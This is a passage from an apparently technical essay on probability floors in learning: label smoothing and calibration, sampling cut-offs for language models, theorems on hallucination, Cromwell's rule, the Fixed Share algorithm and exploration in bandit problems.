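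In a harder test, they combined 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept the most confident tenth of each network's answers. Of these 9,088 answers, 168 were wrong without smoothing and 470 with ε = 0.1. Among the accepted sketches, which look quite unlike the training photographs, the error rate rose from 6.4% without smoothing to 17.8% with ε = 0.1 and 27.4% with ε = 0.3.

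Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the training steps with and without smoothing. Smoothing adds a downward push on the score of the predicted class, equal to ε times the difference between that class's true probability and 1/K. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and about 0.04 for one with a 40% chance. If the network is equally confident in both, the push lowers its confidence more in the better prediction, so wrong answers rise in the ranking.

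This harm comes from putting the floor into training. Mixing the finished predictions with the uniform distribution instead turns a confidence of p into (1−ε)p + ε/K, which keeps the images in the same order. Networks already trained with smoothing can be repaired by dividing the scores for each image by a measure of their overall size and ranking images by the largest result. In these networks, wrong answers tend to have higher raw scores than right answers of the same confidence, so the division moves them down the ranking. Xia and colleagues found that this method recovers most of the lost performance but does little for networks trained without smoothing.

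### Smoothing in the tuning of language models

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Developers first train it to predict a huge amount of text, then usually tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Huang, Lu and Zeng found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) that this instruction tuning makes models overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports the same effect in every language tested, including ones that probably do not appear in the tuning data.

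Smoothing with ε = 0.1 during tuning largely corrected this. In one comparison, it reduced the calibration error of LLaMA3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.050 to 0.012 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.6%.

Smaller models of the same family, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, gained much less. Huang and colleagues argue that these models already have a kind of floor. A network whose last hidden layer is narrow can produce only a limited range of scores, and with a large vocabulary, even its most lopsided scores leave a noticeable total probability for the tokens other than the top one. Such a network can't easily become overconfident, so there is little for smoothing to correct. This explanation is incomplete, because Gemma2-2B is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, of about 256,000 tokens, yet its calibration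 error fell from 0.341 to 0.020. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to an unusual feature, a soft cap on the model's scores.

Better calibration does not necessarily mean better answers. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested five amounts of uniform smoothing while tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to use software tools. Accuracy rose by about three points at best, and with some amounts it was lower than with ordinary tuning. Soft targets that depended on the model and the context did better. As with word counts, the result depends on which outcomes receive the probability as well as on how much is moved.

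### Why language models hedge

Even without label smoothing, language models give some probability to unlikely words. Softmax ensures only that this probability is above zero, while training on log loss makes it substantial.

As with the rain forecasts, setting a small probability too low adds more log loss than setting it too high by the same amount. A model that cannot distinguish a word whose true chance is 1 in 1,000 from one whose true chance is 1 in a billion therefore does better with a high estimate.

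Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, turn this into a simple picture of what a language model is. They treat its distribution over the next word as a mixture:

model = λ × true distribution + (1−λ) × nearly uniform distribution.

The weight λ varies with the context but stays close to 1. This is the mixture formula again, but here the smoothing is a by-product of training and nobody chose ε. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the smoothing persists because models often see each training text only once. Every training step then uses new text, where an unexpected word is always possible.

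The picture is idealised, since a real model's errors are not spread evenly over the vocabulary, but it is still useful. If λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, then in this picture each word that could not really come next gets a probability of at most about 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004. Any word well above that level must then have a true probability above zero.

### Removing the floor to generate text

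A uniform component with a weight of 1% prevents an infinite loss when a model scores existing text, and otherwise adds little to the loss. If the same model generates text by drawing each word from its distribution, about one word in a hundred comes from the uniform component, and that word almost never fits. The chance of generating 100 words without drawing from that component is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 1,000 words it is about 1 in 23,000.

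One bad word can also ruin the text that follows. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. Without smoothing, the model produced text that was coherent over short stretches, such as a passage about a flight controller for a small drone. Smoothed with the uniform distribution, it began with a plausible medical description and then degenerated into strings like "ruled restrained" and "exchanged Volvo". Once the model draws a random word, the last four words form a sequence that never occurred in training. The model has no counts for what comes next, so it draws the next word from the uniform distribution too, and the text does not recover. Neural networks handle unfamiliar contexts better, but they also have to continue from the words they have already produced.

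The usual remedy is to set the probabilities of unlikely words to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. Both then rescale the probabilities of the remaining words to sum to 1. Hewitt and colleagues call this "desmoothing" because it is meant to recover the support of the true distribution, the set of words that could actually come next.

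Top-p often cuts far more than that. For a document that begins with "Donald", the 2019 model GPT-2 large gives the next word "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, "Trump" alone reaches the threshold, so the model can never write about any other Donald. This rule can remove a word with a probability of almost 5%, although the limit for impossible words in the mixture picture is about ten thousand times lower.

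A fixed cut-off, such as 0.0003, solves the Donald problem but excludes plausible words in other contexts. More than ten thousand words could plausibly follow "The", and most of them have probabilities below 0.0003. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose eta sampling, which lowers the cut-off when the model is uncertain. With their typical settings, the cut-off is 0.0009 when the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 33 or fewer equally likely words, and 0.000003 when it is equivalent to a choice among 10,000.

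In a comparison of long documents, human judges preferred the ending from eta sampling 53% of the time and the one from top-p 40% of the time. When prompts repeated a phrase several times, GPT-2 large continued the repetition in 47% of texts with top-p and 26% with eta sampling, probably because top-p often allowed only the word that continued the loop. But cutting many words is an advantage when only one answer is right. For a prompt that listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern.

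### Min-p and its critics

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, propose a simpler rule called min-p, which keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. They designed it mainly for high temperatures, which make text more varied by flattening the distribution. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence about a rainbow resulting from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1, but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, a fraction of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 3.44%, so min-p keeps "sunlight", at 8.1%, and drops "water", which is just below the cut-off at 3.4%. Top-p keeps "water" and many less sensible words.

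On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model Mistral 7B at temperature 3 scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with top-p. The questions have four options, so min-p did no better than guessing, which scores 25%, but it kept the output readable enough to grade. On school mathematics problems, both methods scored highest at 0.7, the lowest temperature in the main comparison, where top-p scored 36.1% and min-p 35.2%.

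*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-analysed the evidence and found no general advantage for min-p. The original report of the human ratings left out a third of the scores, those for ordinary sampling without any cut. With these scores included, min-p was significantly better in 1 of 12 comparisons after a correction for the number of tests. More participants said they preferred ordinary sampling than said they preferred min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran the mathematics problems on models from several families and tuned each sampling method equally, and the methods performed about equally well. With the prompt format corrected, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models.

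So there is good evidence that cutting unlikely words helps when a model spreads a lot of probability over bad ones, as small models do and as any model does at a high temperature. The evidence for one cutting rule over another is much weaker. Cutting may also help less as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues scored text from four sizes of GPT-2 with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. Top-p raised the smallest model's score from 0.59 to 0.87, but the largest model's only from 0.88 to 0.94.

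### Facts that appear once

Cutting unlikely words does not stop a model from making false statements, because every word in a false statement can be likely. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The sentence is ordinary English, but if a model made it up, it is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala prove that good prediction leads to such plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if the training text contains no errors.

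Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and so can't be worked out from one another. In their simplified setting, each training document states at most one such fact, all the statements are true, and the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. The model generates statements without a prompt. It is calibrated if, when all the statements it generates with about the same probability are grouped together, each group's total probability equals its share of real text.

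Suppose the facts in the training text account for 80% of what the source will produce in future, and facts that have not yet appeared account for the other 20%. In the simplest case, a calibrated model assigns 80% of its probability to the known facts and the remaining 20% to statements that were not in the training text. A few of these statements are true, but far more are false, and the model cannot tell them apart, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

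The size of this remainder is the missing mass, which the Good–Turing method estimates by the share of training examples that appear exactly once. This gives a lower bound on the rate of false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

Here n is the number of training documents, and the ratio is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. The bound also requires that, after training, every unseen statement looks equally likely to be true. If 20% of a million training facts appear only once, there are a million plausible falsehoods for each truth, and the model is perfectly calibrated, then at least 19.3% of its statements are false.

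The theorem does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala attribute those errors to other causes, such as limits on the size of the model.

### Models that decline to answer

A model can avoid false statements entirely by only repeating its training text. A model that uses raw frequencies does this, but its log loss becomes infinite as soon as a new fact appears. A model can also answer "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to models that answer questions and may abstain. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the initial training on text. A program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything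 else, never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly.

They also explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives a group of statements a total probability of 70%, but these make up 80% of real text. Scaling their probabilities up to total 80%, and the others down to total 20%, would reduce the log loss by 0.026 nats per statement. Training that can make such a simple adjustment will make it, so large mismatches of this kind should not remain.

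The new bound is also much tighter for questions with few possible answers. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term of the 2024 bound is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound uninformative. The corresponding term in the new theorem is 2/364, or less than 0.01. With 100 million training examples, of which 20% concern birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated base model must answer wrongly at least 18% of the time.

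Developers can train a model further to abstain when it is unsure, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better.

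### New statements

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model that says new things can't avoid false statements by being less calibrated. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model has a positive innovation rate whenever some facts are missing from the data, but an uncalibrated model can have one too.

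The proof takes only a few lines. Let K now be the largest possible number of true statements, and U the number of statements that do not appear in the training data. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so each has a chance of at most K/U. If the model gives positive probability to even one of them, that statement is false with a probability of at least 1 − K/U. A similar argument limits the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

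false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

If at most one unseen statement in a million is true and δ is 0.01, at least 99.99% of the probability on new statements goes to false ones. More training data does not help unless it also lowers the innovation rate. Kalai and Vempala's original bound did not settle this under the same assumptions, because it became useless for very large amounts of data.

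Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on simple models built from counts of two- to seven-word sequences in 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts they rejected closely tracked the share that was new. The test is limited because the models were primitive and a text can sound like a review without being true.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for facts like birthdays and what people had for lunch, but not for sums a model can calculate or claims it can check. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce false statements without stopping the model from making new statements.

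For arbitrary facts, a probability floor that is right for scoring text is therefore wrong for generating it. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" needs to give some probability to lunches nobody has described yet, because people will type about them. Using the same probabilities to write about what a real person ate last Tuesday produces a fabrication. A model used for both should keep the floor when predicting what others will write, and say "I don't know" when asked what the person ate.

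## Hypotheses given zero or almost zero probability: Cromwell's rule

If a weather service gives rain a probability of zero and it rains, the service can issue a better forecast the next day. A learner that gives a true hypothesis a prior of zero cannot recover so easily, because Bayes's rule only multiplies that zero. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

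Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. If P(H) is zero, so is the result for any evidence with a positive probability. A prior of 1 is just as permanent, because the opposite hypothesis then has a prior of zero. (Draper (2020), in *STAT 131*, a quiz for a university statistics course, asks students to prove both.)

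Lindley's best-known example is the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. He advised giving it a little probability, perhaps one in a million, because otherwise you would remain unconvinced even if astronauts came back with cheese. Suppose they bring back several samples, and each independently gives a test result that is 1,000 times as likely if the moon is cheese as if it is rock. With a prior of one in a million, the odds on cheese rise to about 1 to 1,000 after one sample, about even after two and about 1,000 to 1 after three, whereas with a prior of zero they stay at zero however many samples are tested.

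Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed the name "Cromwell's rule". In August 1650, shortly before the Battle of Dunbar, Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's version of the rule says that if a quantity has finitely many possible values, none of them should get a probability of zero. He exempts matters of logic, such as the millionth digit of π, which a calculation can settle. (Before anyone does the calculation, a learner may still need probabilities for such digits, and the logical inductors of a later section supply them.)

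False zeros can be hard to spot in an ordinary statistical model. Lindley describes a scientist who models a sequence of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives a probability of ½ that the next digit is a one, because the model gives zero probability to every other bias. A second scientist allows any bias, and soon gives a one a probability close to the proportion of ones so far. But if the sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, this scientist also keeps predicting ½, because the model rules out any dependence between one digit and the next. A model in which each digit depends on the previous one handles alternation but fails on 011011011, and more complex models fail on other patterns. Lindley advises working with a simple model that has most of the probability, and abandoning it if unexpected data count against it.

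### The betting argument

Regularity is the thesis that every possible proposition should get a positive probability. In 1955, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny each published an argument for it based on bets. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of zero, and regards a bet as fair if its price equals its expected value. To them, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth nothing, so they will give one away, even though they lose £1 if it rains and gain nothing if it doesn't.

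Strict coherence requires that no combination of bets at one's own prices can lose unless it can also win. Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018) prove in *Strict coherence on many-valued events* that this requirement is equivalent to regularity, even for events that can be partly true.

A person can violate regularity without explicitly giving anything zero probability. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives the example of someone who assigns 50% to rain tomorrow and 50% to rain and heat together, which leaves nothing for a cool, rainy day. At those prices, the person will sell a £10 ticket on rain for £5 and buy a £10 ticket on rain and heat for £5. The two tickets cancel unless the day is cool and rainy, in which case the person loses £10. The paper proves that a set of bets like this exists whenever someone's stated probabilities cannot be part of a regular distribution.

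None of these losses is certain. In the earlier draw among 1,000 numbers, however, the buyer who valued every ticket at one cent lost $9 whatever number came up. Philosophers call such a sure loss a Dutch book, and use it to argue that probabilities over exclusive outcomes should add up properly. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, points out that the sure-loss argument is more robust than the argument from possible losses. If each ticket in the draw costs a tenth of a cent less, the buyer thinks it is a bargain but still loses $8. But if the rain ticket costs even a tenth of a cent, its seller makes money when it doesn't rain. The case for regularity therefore depends on how people should treat bets priced at exactly their expected value. Easwaran argues that expected value need not settle these ties. Someone who gives rain a probability of zero can still accept a free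 ticket and refuse to give one away, because the ticket might pay.

This reply seems convincing, and it makes the betting argument a weak reason to avoid zeros. The better reason is the effect on learning.

### Infinitely many possibilities

If a quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, regularity cannot be satisfied. Easwaran gives the example of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The probability that it lands in a strip around the board's vertical centre line equals the fraction of the board the strip covers, whether that is a hundredth or a millionth. The line lies inside every such strip, so the probability that the dart's exact centre lands on the line is smaller than any positive real number, even though it could land there.

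The problem does not depend on the dart's uniform distribution. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can have a probability of 10% or more, at most 100 can have 1% or more, and so on. Every outcome with a positive probability appears at some stage of this count, so one can number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. A line has too many points to number this way, so most of them have zero probability.

Lindley's version of the rule for continuous quantities is that the probability density should never be zero, so that every interval gets a positive probability. That is enough for learning from real instruments, which have limited precision and so report an interval. Easwaran adds that a probability of zero is permanent only if the evidence has a positive probability. If someone could learn that a dart had landed exactly on the centre line of a dartboard, Bayes's formula would give 0/0, but more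 general definitions of conditional probability can still give a sensible answer.

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to preserve regularity with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that infinitesimals do not help. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin once a second forever, and let x be the probability that every flip lands heads. The first flip lands heads with probability ½, so the probability that every later flip lands heads is 2x. Now suppose that another fair coin starts one second later. Its probability of landing heads forever should be x, because this is the same experiment with a later start. It should also be 2x, because its flips happen at the same times as the first coin's flips from the second onward. So x = 2x, which means that x is zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities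 are allowed.

Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that Williamson's argument does not refute regularity because it rests on the false assumption that a sequence of flips keeps its probability when it is shifted in time. A drawback of this reply is that two physically identical experiments can have different probabilities just because one starts later.

Who is right matters little for a learner because, as Easwaran notes, an infinitesimal prior has the same defect as a prior of zero. Evidence with an ordinary positive probability can multiply the prior by a trillion, but the product is still infinitesimal. A learner with an infinitesimal prior for the moon being made of green cheese would satisfy regularity but would never believe the astronauts who brought back samples of it.

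### Hypotheses that nobody has listed

Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) that regularity conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, an argument Greco summarises in *Humility and Complexity* (2025). Some imaginable gambles have an infinite expected payoff. One pays £2 with probability ½, £4 with probability ¼, £8 with probability ⅛ and so on, so each possible payoff adds £1 to the expected value. Ordering either coffee or tea could lead to such a gamble, though this is absurdly unlikely. If both possibilities have a positive probability, both drinks have an infinite expected value, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. If infinite losses are possible too, the expected values may be undefined. One can avoid these problems by assuming a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, but that is a substantial extra assumption.

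Greco's own objection is that people can't keep track of a probability for every coherent hypothesis. A poker player deciding whether to call a bet considers which of the 52 standard cards the opponent might hold, but not an "earl of quills", a card that might turn up only as part of an elaborate joke. The probabilities of the standard cards already sum to one, so everything else gets zero.

The player could reserve 1% for "something else", but this catch-all hypothesis makes no predictions. Bayes's rule needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how likely a particular card is under a hypothesis nobody has thought of. Greco therefore takes open-mindedness to be the willingness to replace a model when it stops working. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek distinguishes two ways of failing to be regular: giving a possibility a probability of zero, and giving it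 no probability at all. Greco's suggestion is most useful for possibilities with no probability, since someone can add them to the list of hypotheses later.

Most of these difficulties disappear if Cromwell's rule is read as advice about empirical hypotheses that people can name. Lindley originally stated it for finite sets. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that endless coin flips and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice, and that ordinary probabilities can be regular "enough" for the cases that do. A doctor who has thought of a rare disease should not give it zero probability. The rule does not help with a disease the doctor has never heard of. In that case, the doctor has to notice that every disease they have considered predicts the symptoms badly. Hájek's objection remains under this reading, because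 people can name gambles with infinite expected payoffs.

### No equal floor for infinitely many hypotheses

The hypotheses that people can name may still form an infinite list. In a series of daily measurements, for example, the shortest repeating cycle might be one day, two days, three days and so on. These hypotheses are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If each had a probability of at least c, for some positive number c, then any n of them would have a total probability of at least nc, which exceeds 1 when n is greater than 1/c. An infinite list contains more than 1/c hypotheses however small c is, so no positive floor can apply to all of them.

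With a probability floor of 1 in 1,000, there can be at most 1,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses, and with a floor of one in a trillion, at most a trillion. For any floor c above zero, only finitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a probability of c or more, so the probabilities in an infinite list of them must shrink toward zero.

The learner can choose how quickly the probabilities shrink. One option, which Greco mentions, is to halve the probability at each step: ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Another is to give hypothesis number k a probability of 1/(k(k+1)), which starts with ½, ⅙ and 1/12. These also sum to one, because each term equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and everything in the sum cancels except the initial 1. The second sequence shrinks much more slowly, giving hypothesis number 1,000 a probability of about one in a million, compared with about 10⁻³⁰¹ from halving.

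The resulting cost is easy to calculate. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The probability that it gives to the whole data set is therefore the sum, over all hypotheses, of the prior times the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. Keeping only the term for hypothesis H and taking −ln, as with the mixture formula, gives

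learner's total loss ≤ total loss of H + ln(1/P(H)).

If hypothesis number 1,000 is true, its low prior adds at most 693 nats with halving and 13.8 nats with the slower formula. Each limit is a total for the whole run of predictions, however long it is.

A common choice is a prior that shrinks as the hypothesis's description gets longer. For example, hypotheses could be strings of letters and spaces followed by an end marker, which makes 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and the marker). A string of n characters then gets a prior of 28⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, the chance of producing it by typing symbols at random until the marker comes up. Every string has a positive prior and the priors sum to exactly one, although much of the total goes to gibberish.

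Lindley describes a scientist who expects a fair coin but observes a one at every position that is a prime number and a zero everywhere else. The scientist can think of no alternative with a reasonable probability, and can conclude only that something unusual has happened. With the typing prior, the description "one at every prime" has 18 characters, so its prior is 28⁻¹⁹, or e⁻⁶³·³. Each digit that fits the pattern doubles the odds of this hypothesis against the fair coin, which adds 0.693 nats to the log odds. After 92 digits it is the more probable hypothesis, even if the fair coin started with a probability close to 1. The result depends on the language, since one without a word for "prime" would need a longer description and therefore more data.

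### Why "not zero" is too weak

A prior of 10⁻³⁰¹ obeys Cromwell's rule but is of little practical use. If the true hypothesis gains 0.1 nats per observation on its main rival, it needs about 6,930 observations to make up for that prior. (A gain of 0.1 nats is about what a forecaster earns on average by saying 61% instead of 39% when the true chance is 61%.)

Learning can itself produce a weight this low. Suppose hypotheses A and B start at 50% each, and B loses 0.1 nats more than A in every round. Each round multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e⁻⁰·¹, so after 1,000 rounds it is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This does no harm unless the world changes. Suppose it does, and A now loses 0.1 nats more than B in every round. B's relative weight grows at the same rate as it fell, so B needs another 1,000 rounds to equal A's weight. For almost all of that time, the learner's predictions are nearly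 identical to A's, so the learner loses about 99 nats more than B over those 1,000 rounds.

This learner gave both A and B nonzero probabilities, but it wrongly gave zero probability to a third possibility, that A predicts better for a while and then B does. Bayes's rule compares how well A and B have predicted over the whole history, which is right only if the same hypothesis is best throughout.

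### The Fixed Share algorithm

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, give hypotheses a way to recover. Their method, called Fixed Share, has two steps after each round. It first updates the weights by Bayes's rule. Then each hypothesis gives up a small share α of its weight, which the method divides equally among the others. With two hypotheses, a weight of w after the Bayes step becomes

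(1−α)w + α(1−w) = α + (1−2α)w.

No weight can then be lower than α. With N hypotheses, the floor is α/(N−1). This is the mixture formula again, but the method applies it to the weights of hypotheses, and does so in every round. (With infinitely many hypotheses, equal shares are impossible, for the reason given above, but a learner can return weight in proportion to the original priors.)

With α = 0.01 in the example, B's weight settles at about 9.5% instead of falling to e⁻¹⁰⁰. This is well above the 1% floor because B receives a new share in every round and loses only about a tenth of its weight in the Bayes step. After the change, B catches up in 18 rounds instead of 1,000. If B had predicted so badly that its weight was at the floor, it would need 25 rounds. Recovery from the floor is faster with repeated shares than with a single increase to 1% followed by ordinary Bayesian updating,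 which would take 46 rounds, since ln 99 is 4.6 and B gains 0.1 per round.

While A is the better hypothesis, the learner loses about 0.009 extra nats per round because B holds a share of the weight. Over all 2,000 rounds, Fixed Share loses about 20 nats more than someone who used A for the first half and B for the second, while the plain Bayesian learner loses 100 nats more than that person.

Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, interpret α as the probability that the best hypothesis changes from one round to the next. Fixed Share is then ordinary Bayesian learning about whole sequences of hypotheses, such as "A for 1,000 rounds, then B". Plain Bayesian updating of A and B is the special case in which α is zero, so it gives zero probability to any sequence that switches hypotheses. Fixed Share with a positive α gives those sequences some probability,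 which in effect applies Cromwell's rule to the possibility of change.

### The price of being ready for change

Regret here means the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best sequence of hypotheses that changes k times. Over T rounds, Herbster and Warmuth's bound for a constant α, as Adamskiy and colleagues state it, is

regret ≤ ln N + k ln(N−1) + k ln(1/α) + (T−k−1) ln(1/(1−α)).

The first term accounts for finding the initial hypothesis among N, and the second for finding the new one after each change. Each change also adds ln(1/α), which is 4.6 nats for α = 0.01. The last term adds about α for every round without a change. In the example, the last term is 20.1 nats and the whole bound is 25.4 nats.

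The best α is about k/T, the actual frequency of changes. The bound is then roughly

ln N + k ln(N−1) + k ln(T/k) + k.

With one change in 2,000 rounds, this gives an α of 0.0005 and a bound of 9.3 nats. A learner seldom knows in advance how often changes occur, but it can estimate α as it goes along. Bousquet shows in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* that estimating α adds the same loss as learning the bias of a coin. With Laplace's rule, that loss is at most about 7.6 nats over 2,000 rounds.

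Another option is to let α shrink over time. Adamskiy and colleagues analyse a version with α = 1/t in round t, whose regret is at most ln N + k ln(N−1) + (k+1) ln T. The table applies these bounds to two hypotheses. Its figure for the plain Bayesian learner after a change comes from the example.

| Method | One change in 2,000 rounds | No change in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes | 100 nats in the example; no general limit | 0.7 nats |
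| Fixed Share, α = 0.01 | 25 nats | 10,051 nats |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.0005 | 9.3 nats | 501 nats |
| Fixed Share, α = 1/t | 16 nats | 14.5 nats |

A shrinking share adds little loss if changes are rare, but adapts too slowly if they are frequent. With a share of 1/t, the share falls to one in a million by round 1,000,000, and each change can then add about 14 nats of loss, compared with 4.6 for a constant share of 0.01. A faster decline, with α = 1/t², adds less than one nat to the plain Bayesian bound over the whole run, but late changes add about twice as much loss as with 1/t. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. They consider the worst-case regret against the best single hypothesis on every interval of rounds. For log loss, no algorithm can have lower regret than every version of Fixed Share on some intervals without having higher regret on others.

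A constant share is therefore wasteful if the best hypothesis stays the same for long enough. Suppose B remains the better hypothesis after the change at round 1,000. Fixed Share with α = 0.01 is far ahead at first, but it keeps losing an extra 0.009 nats per round. By about round 11,000, it has lost more than the plain Bayesian learner. Sharing also doesn't help if the world changes in a way that no hypothesis on the list predicts well, because the weight then goes back to hypotheses that are still wrong.

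The choice depends on whether the best hypothesis can change over time. A learner deciding whether the moon is rock or cheese needs a positive prior for both, but has no reason to return weight to cheese after every sample of rock, since the moon's composition won't change between samples. A learner choosing between two models of electricity demand does have a reason to return weight to last year's worse model, because a heatwave or a new factory can make it the better one.

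## Trying actions at random: ε-greedy learning

A learner that chooses actions gets data only about the action it took, whereas a forecaster sees the weather whatever the forecast was. If the learner wrongly estimates that an action is poor and stops taking it, it gets no new data to correct the estimate.

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B 50%. A greedy learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B succeeds. A's success rate is then zero, while B's can never fall to zero because it includes that first success. The learner therefore never tries A again and loses 0.1 successes per round on average. This start alone contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round to the expected loss. The total is somewhat higher, because the learner can also get stuck on B after a different start.

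The simplest remedy is ε-greedy learning, which picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one that looks best. With K options, every option then has a probability of at least ε/K. With ε = 0.1, a learner that wrongly prefers B still tries A about once every 20 rounds, and A's record soon improves. But after the learner has settled on A, it still picks B in 5% of rounds, which costs 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per round for ever. That is a quarter of the greedy learner's minimum loss. (All this assumes that trying a bad option does no lasting harm, which is not true of irreversible actions.)

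### Exploring less over time

Regret here is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With a constant ε it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, since the random choices cost as much in round 1,000,000 as in round 1,000. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that a shrinking ε does much better. Their rule for round t is

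ε = min(1, cK/(d²t)).

The number d must be above zero and no larger than the gap between the best and second-best options. If c is above 5, the probability of choosing any given inferior option in round t is at most about c/(d²t). The sum of 1/t over T rounds is roughly ln T, so regret grows only logarithmically. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that no method can do better than logarithmic growth in general.

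The conditions on c and d ensure that the learner explores enough. By round t it has tried each option at random about (c/d²) ln t times, and the chance that these tries give a misleading ranking falls faster than 1/t. If ε shrank much faster, the lock-in would return. With ε = 1/t², a learner averages only 0.4 random choices after its first two rounds, however long it runs.

In the example, K is 2 and d can be 0.1, so with c at about 5 the rule gives ε = 1,000/t. The learner chooses entirely at random for 1,000 rounds and then explores less and less. Over a million rounds, it loses about 395 successes to random choices, compared with 5,000 for a constant ε of 0.1. The constant rate has the smaller total loss until about round 49,000, so a short project may have no reason to use the shrinking rate.

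The rule also requires some knowledge of the gap, which a learner seldom has. Auer and colleagues tested the rule on seven problems with two or ten options, for 100,000 rounds each. With the best c for each problem, it nearly always beat the other methods. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance usually dropped quickly when c was wrong. The rule also did worse when there were many inferior options of differing quality, because it spread its random tries evenly over them.

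### Exploring where the uncertainty is

Other methods have no fixed minimum and explore an option only as long as they are unsure about it. The upper confidence bound method UCB1, from the same paper, adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the highest total. For an option tried n times by round t, the bonus is

√(2 ln t / n).

After 100 rounds, an option tried once would have a bonus of 3.0, and one tried 99 times would have a bonus of 0.3. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learner would return to the first option even if it had failed on its only try. UCB1 chooses deterministically, so in any round every option but one has a zero probability of being chosen. But the bonus of an option that is not chosen keeps growing until the learner tries it again. UCB1 can be run without knowing the gap, and its regret in the example is at most about 1,100 successes over a million rounds.

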